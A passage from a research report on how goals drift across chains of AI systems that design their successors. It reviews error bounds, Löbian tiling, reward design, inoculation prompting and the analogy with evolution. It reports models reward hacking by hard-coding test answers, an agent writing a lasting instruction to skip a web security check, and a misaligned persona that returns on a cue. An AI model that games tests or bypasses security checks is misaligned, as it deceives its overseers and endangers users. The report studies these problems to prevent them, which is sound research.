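| Wrong utility function | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | ε = 0.01: 0.2 at any step |
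| Wrong model of the world | $2/(1-\gamma)-2/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ | ε = 0.01: about 1.7 at any step |
| Discounting too heavily | depends on both discount factors | 0.9 instead of 0.99: about 87 at any step |

Because these agents choose perfectly according to their own utility functions, the last three losses do not grow. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function has no reason to adopt a worse one, so it keeps the same error forever. In the terms used above, carryover is 1 and new error is zero.

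A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large. Suppose an agent can have either full utility for seven steps and none afterwards, or none for seven steps and full utility from then on. If it uses a discount factor of 0.9, it values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it takes the first. With the correct factor of 0.99, the values are 6.8 and 93.2.

The bound for a wrong utility function also requires the error to be small in every possible situation. The incomplete objectives that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied don't meet this condition, since they leave out whole attributes that can fall very far.

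Tětek and colleagues also prove that at any later step where the agent is still within ε of the best choice, its current policy is at most ε worse than the first one. A check that held every successor to the same tolerance would therefore stop the exponential growth. Their model has no such check, because they assume that people cannot correct the agent. The exponential result also describes the worst case, and they do not claim that typical agents would decline this fast.

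Less discounting slows the decline. The possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and about every 229 steps at γ = 0.99. If an agent acted for a fixed number of steps without discounting, the same argument would limit the later loss to ε, because future losses would count in full from the start.

The bound is an average over what the agent may observe, so it allows rare disasters. With the same numbers as before, a successor could act perfectly except after one observation that has a 1% probability, when it would lose 9 units. The expected loss is 0.09, which the agent would tolerate.

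### Agents that demand proof

An agent could try to avoid such losses by accepting only changes it has proved to be good. Everitt and colleagues describe an early design of this kind, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. This approach runs into a problem when the successor also acts on proofs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent tiles itself when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself that go on to do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an agent and its successor both use a proof system *T*, and both act only when *T* proves that the action is safe. The first agent cannot list all the actions its successor will take,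 so to approve the successor, it has to prove in general that if *T* proves an action is safe, the action really is safe.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that an agent using a useful proof system *T* cannot prove that the proofs of a successor using *T* are reliable. The theorem states that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* proves *S*. Let *S* be the statement that a certain action is safe. If *T* proves the general rule that whatever it proves is true, then it proves *S* for every action, including the dangerous ones, so its proofs of safety do not distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

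Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", and let *T′* be *T* with the added assumption that *S* is false. Then *T′* can prove that *T* does not prove *S*. This is the same as proving that *T′* is consistent, because adding "*S* is false" to *T* causes a contradiction only if *T* proves *S*. By Gödel's theorem, *T′* is therefore inconsistent, so *T* proves *S*.

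The simplest way around this problem is to give the successor a weaker proof system that *T* can prove reliable. But the successor must then give its own successor a still weaker system, so each agent can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two constructions from the tiling work that avoid this decline. They produce an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. The paper also discusses making the problem easier by restricting the agents, such as by letting the second agent prove theorems but not act, or by forbidding the machine to rewrite certain parts of its code.

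In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares used the term Vingean reflection for an agent's task of trusting a future self whose thinking it cannot predict in detail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes what can go wrong when agents trust their future selves without a reason. In the procrastination paradox, for example, a robot has to water a plant once, on any day it chooses. Each day it is sure that it will do so later, so it never does. Its belief never leads to a contradiction, but it is false.

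Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for bounded proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses that version to analyze a program that cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies meet and the length limit is high enough, both find the proof and cooperate. This works because finding the proof causes the cooperation being proved, whereas proving that an action is safe has no effect on whether it is safe.

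The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can reason about themselves. This happens when a logic allows sentences that refer to themselves and assumes that an agent draws the conclusions that follow from what it knows, knows what it knows, and knows every theorem of its logic. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency and the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but they require giving up some standard assumptions.

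### Agents that rely on expected value

An agent may not need proof if it can trust a successor based on probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. The paper studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, meaning they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

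Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. Every plan that involves self-modification then has a counterpart with the same behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent cannot gain by modifying itself. But such an agent makes only one decision, so the question of whether it can trust its later decisions does not arise.

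Another theorem in the paper concerns an agent that decides as it goes along. For example, a robot might be able to fix its response to a future alarm today or wait to decide until the alarm sounds. If it believes its later decision will be as good as fixing the best possible response today, it gains nothing by fixing one now. The robot doesn't have to know which response it will choose, but it does have to know how good that response will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. They regard this assumption as rather strong and call their results mathematical sketches.

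The theorem also allows a self-modification to change only one future response. Demski and colleagues think this limit could be loosened a good deal, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences. The same would apply to a designer trying to learn whether it had started a good chain of successors.

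*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of informal research notes, covers the case where the agent misjudges its later choice by up to ε. The error does not grow in the proof, so no self-modification looks more than ε better than making no change. But that limit applies to one decision. An agent that can be wrong by ε about a modification resembles the ε-optimizer that Tětek and colleagues studied, whose losses can grow over many steps. According to the notes, the error therefore has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for every response that a modification could affect.

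### Successors that have to be trained

In most of these models, an agent writes its successor's goals or behaviour directly. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent chooses a utility function and the next version pursues exactly that function. In *Understanding Trust*, a modification fixes what the agent will do after a given observation. Neither model includes a learning process that could make the successor's goals or behaviour differ from what the agent specified.

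The closest existing systems are agents that edit their own instructions. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent revises both a second agent and its own method of revising. Researchers gave it faulty test tasks that seemed to require ignoring a security check on web connections, which caused it to write a lasting instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction without needing any training, and they wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks even after further rounds on clean tests.

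A designer that trains its successor chooses a method but cannot be sure which goals will result. This undermines the reassuring results for imperfect knowledge, which depend on the utility function staying the same. Suppose every system chooses perfectly by its own utility function, but training makes that function differ from its designer's by up to 0.01 in any situation. After ten layers, the function could differ from the first by as much as 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the bound for a wrong utility function rises from 0.2 after one layer to 2 after ten, out of a possible 10. This linear growth is much slower than in the exponential case, but the bound would not grow at all if training reproduced the designer's utility function exactly.

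A realistic designer would weigh this risk before training a successor if it could foresee the risk. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification will do, and they name relaxing that assumption as an important next step. If a designer assumed that its successor would share its goals whatever the training method, it would be like their ignorant agent and would have no reason to prefer a safe method to a dangerous one.

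A system would need less foresight if an external reward selected among its changes. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), this lets the system avoid what the paper calls the foresight barrier but leaves it dependent on an external judge. The system faces the barrier again once it selects changes by its own criterion. In a chain of AI designers, an external judge would serve as an anchor for the systems' goals.

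## When a deliberately different reward offsets the learner's errors

A designer would do best to copy its own goals into its successor if it could write them directly, but if it has to train the successor, it may do better with a reward that differs from those goals. If it knows how the learner will go wrong, it can choose a reward that is off in the opposite direction, so that the design gap (between its goals and the reward) and the learning gap (between the reward and what the successor learns) cancel.

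### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a search problem. The designer has a score *F* for the learner's whole history *h*, meaning everything the learner does and experiences in its lifetime. The learner itself learns from a reward *R*, which may differ from *F*. The designer looks for the *R* under which this particular learner scores highest on *F*, averaged over the environments it might face:

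$$R^* = \arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h(A,R,E))\big].$$

Here *A* is the learner and *E* is an environment. If *A* always found the best behaviour for whatever reward it received, no reward *R* would do better than *F* itself. Real learners have limited time, memory and foresight, so their behaviour under *F* can fall far short of the best, and a different reward may bring them closer to it.

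A learner of this kind may lack ability without having learned a wrong goal, so its error is not always a learning gap in the strict sense. The offset works the same way in both cases, as a small example shows.

### A reward for getting closer to food

Suppose a learner starts at one end of a corridor six squares long, with food at the other end, five steps away. When it reaches the food, it eats, and new food appears at the opposite end. The designer wants it to eat as many meals as possible. The learner compares only the rewards available on its next step, and it stays put unless moving earns more. If the reward is one point per meal, the first step earns nothing, so the learner never moves.

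If the learner instead earns five points minus its distance from the food at every step, its first step toward the food earns 1 point, while staying put earns 0. The learner therefore moves until it eats, then turns round and repeats this. The reward doesn't depend on meals, yet the learner eats every five steps, which is as often as the corridor allows.

A wall can stop this from working. Suppose the corridor is wider and a wall crosses the direct path three steps from the food, with a gap to one side. Standing at the wall earns 2 points per step. A step towards the gap increases the straight-line distance to the food and earns only 1, so the learner stays at the wall. The designer could measure distance along the open path instead, but only if it knew about the wall.

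Looking further ahead can also stop the different reward from helping, even in the open corridor. Suppose a learner standing beside the food adds up its rewards over the next two steps. It can eat now and start back, for 5 + 1 = 6 points, or wait one step and then eat, for 4 + 5 = 9. It waits, faces the same choice again, and so never eats. A learner that looks five steps ahead also waits forever, although it would have eaten regularly under the plain reward for meals.

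| Learner's foresight | Path to the food | Reward for meals | Reward for closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Open | Never moves | Eats every five steps |
| One step | Wall with a gap | Never moves | Stops at the wall |
| Five steps, preferring earlier rewards | Open | Eats every five steps | Waits beside the food |

The last row matters most for a chain, where later learners may be more capable than those the reward was first chosen for.

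### Experiments with limited learners

Singh and colleagues ran their search on simulated agents in a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. In the first experiment, food was in one corner and water in another. *F* rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry, and a meal removed hunger for one step. Drinking did not raise *F*, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action leads to in each situation. Each agent ran for 75,000 steps.

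The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Many scored higher on *F* than any reward that depended on hunger alone. The best one subtracted 0.05 points per step when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, but only 0.01 when it was just hungry. Every reward that beat the hunger-only ones penalized thirst, and the best thirst penalty was 0.04. Some rewards favored not being thirsty so strongly that the agents drank plenty but ate too seldom, so the offset had to be roughly the right size as well as in the right direction.

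In the second experiment, the food was inside two boxes and escaped if the agent did not eat it right after opening one. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first half of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 rewards favoured a half-open box over a closed one even when the agent was hungry. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes for 10,000 steps, which did not increase *F*, and already knew how to open them when the food arrived. Agents with a hunger-only reward had to start learning at that point. Singh and colleagues offer this as a model of how evolution could have produced drives such as curiosity.

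*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested the link to the learner's limits more directly. In one experiment, a simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for worms, and the researchers varied how many steps ahead it could plan. For each depth, they searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently. At depth 0 the bird moved at random, so no reward could help. At depth 8 or more it could always plan its way to a worm, and the reward for eating alone was already the best possible. At depths in between, adding the second reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning.

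This added reward never became harmful because the researchers chose a new mix at every depth. In the food example, the designer kept the old reward after the learner changed.

Three further experiments gave the bird unlimited planning depth but a faulty picture of its world. The numbers below are worms eaten per step.

| Learner's limit | Random actions | Reward for eating | Best reward found | Reference agent |
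|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the worm from a distance | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Cannot tell apart two squares in a dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Ignores that the wind depends on where the worm is | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The reference agent in the first row keeps track of where it has already looked. In the other two rows, it is the best of the agents that avoid the squares the learner cannot model.

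When rewarded only for eating, the bird that couldn't see distant worms ate about 1/700 as much as a bird moving at random. The best reward for it gave nearly seven times as much weight to trying neglected actions as to eating. In the dark room experiment, the bird with the plain reward kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward there penalized places where the bird's predictions had been wrong, so the bird took the long way round.

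A fifth experiment used a standard test problem in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line. Adding a reward for the tip's height sped up learning at every level of detail in the learner's representation except the coarsest.

### Permitting a hack during training

Developers of language models often train on tests that a model can cheat, and a model that learns to cheat them may start to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In inoculation prompting, developers keep the faulty tests but add an instruction that permits or even requests cheating during training, then remove it before anyone uses the model. They deliberately ask for behaviour they don't want in order to offset the model's tendency to generalize too far.

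Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. Their explanation is that the line makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

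A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to reward hacking. It trained a small Qwen model on programming answers that all passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected result. With two of the four inoculation prompts tested, the model still wrote more correct programs after training than before. Prompts unrelated to hacking did much worse. In most settings, prompts that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tended to prevent it better when used in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

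Both papers used supervised training on fixed examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues applied inoculation to reinforcement learning at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The models in that study wrote out their reasoning throughout and received the same prompt when producing answers and when learning from them, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Later tests used ordinary prompts without the permission. Inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train its Claude models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe the use of inoculation for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

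MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried ordinary safety training based on human feedback. It removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. They also tested a version of inoculation in which they rewrote the prompts in finished transcripts and then trained the model on them, but this did not prevent the misalignment.

Later results from reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated in nearly every training task while the prompt included a line pointing to a loophole, but almost never after the researchers removed it. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work by Wong and colleagues that found only partial protection against reward hacking, and other work that attributes part of the benefit to having any fixed training prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*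 (2026) also reports that inviting the bad behaviour in the prompt makes the model explore it earlier in training, so training reinforces it sooner.

Inoculation can also leave a model that still misbehaves when given a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary data mixed with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those answers. The training prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed this in nine of ten training runs. When the researchers used that prompt again after training, the rate was close to 100%. In some runs, even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back.

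These were small supervised experiments. Dubiński and colleagues suggest why the method worked better at Anthropic. In a test with false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies in 11.6% of cases with the inoculation prompt present after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with written reasoning cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same answers with the reasoning removed still gave 6.3%, so the reasoning explains only part of the drop. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured their 75 to 90% figure without the training prompt, so it does not show how the models behave when that prompt is present.

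This could be a particular problem in a chain, because an AI designer regularly reads and writes training prompts, and some may resemble the one that permitted its own hacks. None of these experiments tested a model as a designer.

Researchers have proposed repairs. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the inoculation prompt with a small add-on to the network that a user cannot reproduce by typing. It also finds that these prompts often fail to bring out the behaviour they are meant to cover, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples to narrow the cues.

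### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A learner can also allow for errors made by its designer. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, contrast their problem with that of Singh and colleagues, where the learner is limited. In theirs, the designer is. Their robot treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and it assumes that designers tend to state rewards that work well in the training environment:

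$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi)\mid \tilde r, \tilde M\,]\big).$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the stated reward, *r*<sup>\*</sup> is the reward the designer has in mind, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment. The symbol ξ stands for what a robot following $\tilde r$ would do there, and β for how skilled the robot assumes the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible *r*<sup>\*</sup>.

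Their main example is a designer who forgets about lava. Suppose the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10-point penalty. The designer could have stated a reward that leaves lava out or one that penalizes it. If there was no lava in training, both rewards would have produced the same behaviour, so the designer's choice tells the robot nothing about lava and the odds stay even. Later the robot meets a lava field. Crossing it earns 5 points if lava is harmless and −5 if it is not, while a detour earns 4. Crossing earns 0 on average, so the robot takes the detour.

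Now suppose the same lava field had been part of training. With β = 1, a designer who considered lava harmless would leave it out with probability

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+e^{4}}\approx 0.73.$$

For a designer who knew that lava was harmful, the probability is $e^{-5}/(e^{-5}+e^{4})$, or about 0.0001. The robot would therefore be more than 99.9% sure that lava is harmless and would cross it.

In grid-world tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this inference with cautious planning. Their robot avoided lava that the stated reward left out, even when it had no ready-made lava detector.

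The second calculation also shows how the method can fail. If the robot wrongly assumes that the designer tested it near lava, it draws the same confident conclusion and drives in. The inference also goes wrong if the stated reward already produced bad behaviour in training and the designer didn't notice, because the robot will take that behaviour as intended. Nor can the robot infer an intended reward that is missing from its list of possible rewards. Finally, a robot that avoids everything new will also avoid new things that are useful.

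The robot must also know what kind of learner the designer had in mind. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method assumes that the stated reward, the alternative rewards, and an agent's behavior under each are known. In the food example, a far-sighted learner that knew the designer had a short-sighted one in mind could work out that rewarding closeness made that learner eat, and conclude that the designer wanted it to eat. If it assumed that the designer had a learner like itself in mind, it would conclude that the designer wanted it to wait beside the food.

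More evidence about the designer can help. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer states a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot combines them to estimate the true one. The method assumes the designer chooses each reward independently. If the designer forgets the same thing every time, the extra rewards make the robot more confident without making it more accurate.

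Even a learner that infers intent perfectly recovers only the intent of whoever stated the reward. In the hospital example, Model B would learn Model A's goal rather than the hospital's.

### Knowing the error and keeping it constant

An offset can make things worse even if it is in the right direction. Suppose a designer expects a learner's error to be 4 units and sets an offset of 4. If the real error is 3, only 1 unit remains. But if a more capable successor has an error of 1, the same offset leaves it 3 units off in the opposite direction, three times as far off as with no offset. An offset helps only while the learner's error is more than half the size of the offset.

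A reward that offsets a learner's flaw can still work when the environment changes, if the flaw stays the same. Sorg and colleagues took the best reward from the dark room and used it in the windy environment, where it earned 0.0782 worms per step, close to the 0.0806 from the reward chosen for that environment. Both rewards steered the bird away from places it could not model. In the food example, by contrast, a single wall was enough to make the reward for closeness fail.

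A designer also has to know about an error before offsetting it. Wichers and colleagues list this as a limit of inoculation prompting, since nobody can write a prompt for a hack they have not thought of. Small changes in wording can matter too. In a test on flattery, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it far less effective. Early results also suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training.

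If the designer cannot predict the learner's error, it can test different rewards, as Singh and colleagues did, or keep adjusting the reward while the agent learns. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method for the second approach, which could let the offset change as the learner does. Both approaches need a reliable way to score the results by *F*, which is easy when *F* counts worms but much harder when *F* stands for what people want from an AI system.

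In a chain, even a good offset reduces only the new error, as better foresight does, and leaves the inherited error in place.

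## Evolution compared with a designer that can plan ahead

A designer needs foresight to choose a reward that offsets a learner's errors. Natural selection has no foresight, and it produced the best-known case of goals diverging from what evolution selected for. It shaped the brain's reward system, and people learn what to want under that system. The results include contraception and a taste for sweets that harms health. Some AI researchers use this history to predict how AI will develop, while others think it is a poor guide to what a designer who plans ahead would produce.

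### From reproduction to reward to human goals

Natural selection spreads genes that leave more copies of themselves than their rivals do. Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success at passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Over many generations, selection produced brains that treat sweet tastes and sex as rewards and injuries as penalties. Each person learns from these rewards and penalties and comes to want things such as ice cream, a pet dog or the respect of colleagues. Selection is the designer here, the reward system and the brain's way of learning are the method, and the adult is the trained system. Selection is also the outer search, and each of its steps includes a lifetime of learning.

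The familiar examples belong mostly to the design gap. Sweets taste good even when they make people ill, and sex still feels good with contraception, because the reward system rewards things that used to lead to reproduction, not reproduction itself. The learning gap appears when people give up reward for something they have come to care about. In an example from the AI researcher Quintin Pope, pressing a button would flood a person's reward system but kill a beloved family member, and most people would not press it.

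Hubinger and colleagues describe the same facts but place the reward system on the learner's side rather than the designer's. They treat reproduction as the training objective and the human mind as what the search found, so the whole divergence between human goals and reproduction counts as inner misalignment.

Selection intends nothing, but the effect that made a trait spread can stand in for an intention. For example, selection kept hearts because they pump blood, not because of the rhythm of their beating. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009) cites a nineteenth-century critic who summed up Darwin's theory as the claim that making a perfect machine does not require knowing how to make it, and Dennett accepts that claim. For a reward system produced by selection, the design gap is then the difference between the effect that made the system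 spread and what it rewards.

This substitute is less exact than a real intention. Dennett also describes a vending machine built to accept American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal. The mechanism stays the same, but American quarters now count as the mistakes if the new owner chose the machine to detect the local coins. Dennett holds that when the evidence supports two accounts of a mechanism's function equally well, no deeper fact settles which is right. People can at least ask a human designer what she meant.

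### The argument that AI goals will diverge too

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for pessimism in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct and plausibly do not know that this will give them food in winter. In the few existing studies, squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hid. Beavers similarly plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that engineers have silenced. An animal that understood winter and planned for it might do better, but its ancestors had to survive many winters before any brain could plan that far ahead.

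Human tastes arose in the same order. In the ancestral environment, flavour went with nutrition and nutrition went with reproduction, so a liking for sweetness was good enough, and it was much easier for genes to produce than a concept of health. *Thou Art Godshatter* asks why humans, who can imagine the consequences of their actions, have any motive besides fitness. Part of the answer is that people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries, and their motives are far older. Once technology let people make food to suit their tastes, the tastiest food was no longer the healthiest.

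Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training neural networks, to work in a similar way. It strengthens whatever most easily improves the score, which may not be what the programmers want. Their example is flattery. Human raters often do not distinguish an answer that helps from one that makes the user feel helped, and the two think current models have learned to seek approval. (In this report's terms, this is mainly a design gap, because the ratings reward flattery.) Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI developers are in the position of natural selection, not of an engineer, and that a very capable AI would pursue strange goals and cause human extinction as a side effect.

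Human evolution shows that long selection for one thing can produce a capable creature that wants something else, but it cannot show how large the difference will be when the designer can plan ahead. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, the pessimist calls evolution the only example of an outer search producing a general intelligence. He admits that evolution differs from gradient descent but thinks the differences do not affect the lesson, while his critics think they do.

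Humans now design AI systems, so they also show what can happen at the next layer. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for people to give up love and friendship and only maximize fitness just because they have learned where these feelings came from. AI developers are not trying to build systems that maximize reproduction either. If they fully succeeded in giving an AI their own goals, its goals would be exactly as far from maximizing reproduction as theirs are. The carryover factor would be 1, even though the developers understand how their goals came to differ from what evolution selected for.

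### Conditions that AI training need not repeat

Pope's main reply is that the human case has specific causes, which developers can avoid. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he addresses the idea that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead while alignment fails to keep up, as human abilities supposedly did. To repeat what happened to humans, he argues, a developer would have to do three things:

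- build an inner learner whose own training objective leaves out what the developer wants;
- give it roughly a billion times as much optimization as the outer search;
- let it run without supervision or intervention.

The second condition rests on a rough calculation. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what each human generation learns, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Human abilities jumped because culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost. Pope sees no comparable store of lost learning to recover in AI training, because developers put most of their computing power into one large run instead of millions of small ones that they then delete.

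He also disputes that modern human behaviour shows a trained system failing in a new environment. A child born today is trained from the start on supermarkets and video games. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore separate training runs with different data, rather than one system that trained on the savannah and then moved to a city.

This objection works against a simple comparison with the red doors of the maze, where one agent learns in one place and fails in another. It works less well for chains in which each AI system designs the next one's training. The reward system that trains a modern child evolved under older conditions, and evolution has had little time to change it. An AI designer would create a similar situation if it reused its predecessor's reward for a new model and a new task.

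Hubinger and colleagues had already pointed out that evolution also differs in having to pass everything it specifies about the brain through DNA, and that early humans could not have learned about genes from anything they saw or heard. Pope goes further, arguing that no ancestral human could value genetic fitness, because none had the concept, and that selection cannot favour a trait nobody has. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about what people want. This removes one obstacle, although a model can understand an intention without adopting it.

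In a later discussion of the post, one reader asked another, who had praised it, whether training on very long chains of written reasoning comes close to meeting Pope's three conditions. The second reader answered that developers can reward the reasoning itself, whereas natural selection never had access to what an animal perceived, and that the model keeps what it has learned about human values from one problem to the next. This reader expected developers to eventually give up part of this advantage by moving to reasoning that people cannot read.

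Pope is more cautious about AI systems that refine their own training data. He thinks data shape a model's values far more than its architecture does, and that repeated refinement could move a system's values away from those people accept. He still considers the risk manageable, because training a model to act a certain way mostly makes it act that way in similar situations. But he concedes that the long-term effects of training future models on the outputs of current ones may be less predictable. His case is therefore weakest when models choose the training data for their successors.

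### Whether human numbers count as success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell accepts the analogy but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that evolution should be judged by its own measure of success, which he takes to be the number of copies of human genes. By that measure, he estimates, humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical species of great ape. He doesn't think individuals' use of contraception matters, since a design can succeed even if many of its parts fail. He adds that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations whose builders had died out that way.

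The ruins are weak evidence, because nobody knows of another species that reached this stage. Critics also disputed the score, replying that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Suppose carriers of a gene always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene harms everyone as it spreads, so that the growth factor for non-carriers falls from 1.10 per generation to 0.90. At first the population grows by about 10% per generation. When everyone carries the gene, the factor is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the population shrinks by 1% per generation. This counts as failure by Cannell's measure, even though the gene has succeeded by the relative one.

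Cannell answered that groups and species also compete, which creates pressure against such genes. His critics consider that pressure much weaker than selection within a species. Dennett's vending machine example suggests that the argument may have no final answer, because evolution has no intention to consult. This uncertainty matters less for AI, because the people who started the chain can say that they would not accept large numbers of something they never wanted.

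One participant in the discussion expected evolution to correct low birth rates. Populations with few children would give way to others with more, until people either wanted children more strongly or became less able to avoid having them. Another participant replied that culture now changes much faster than genes, so selection may never catch up. If so, an error can persist even though the process that would correct it is still running.

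### Selective breeding

Some critics prefer to compare AI training with dog breeding. A breeder decides where the dogs live, watches how they behave and chooses which ones reproduce. Over roughly ten thousand years alongside humans, dogs have developed smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and strong hormonal responses to human faces. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The result is fairly encouraging if judged by what the breeders wanted instead of by genetic fitness.

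AI developers have even more control than breeders in some respects. They can choose every training example and reward, and gradient descent adjusts each parameter in a useful direction, while a breeder must wait for a suitable variation to appear. But breeders start with an animal whose main traits they already know. Even so, they select on visible behaviour, so a dog that loves people and a dog that loves being petted may look equally good to them. If either dog became vastly more capable, it might prefer a world of ideal owners to a world that suits actual humans.

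Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that breeding animals for friendliness might keep working until they were far more capable than today's humans. He assumes that the smartest of the currently friendly humans would run the process carefully and continuously, so their judgement would guide every generation. In a chain of AI designers, the AI systems would gradually take over the breeders' role, and human judgement would guide the process only as long as people kept inspecting the results and could still understand them.

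### Byrnes and the designer called Ev

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes rejects evolution as a model of how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like those of humans. The analogy makes three claims: an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm alone is the AGI. Byrnes thinks any two of these could be true, but not all three.

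His alternative compares the human genome to the code that programmers write for training a model. A lifetime of learning is then like training, and an adult is like the trained model. Engineers take the place of evolution, which makes the process intelligent design. He argues that people built flying machines by studying flight and testing designs instead of evolving them, and that people will develop AGI in the same way. Because learning algorithms take a lot of computation to run and rest on fairly simple principles, he also expects humans to write them more efficiently than an automated search could find them.

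Byrnes supported his case against automated search by writing that people had directly invented every well-known learning algorithm. An outer search has since found DiscoRL's competitive learning rule. This weakens his case but doesn't show that automated search will produce AGI. AI agents that write training code fit his account better than automated search does, since they take the engineer's role.

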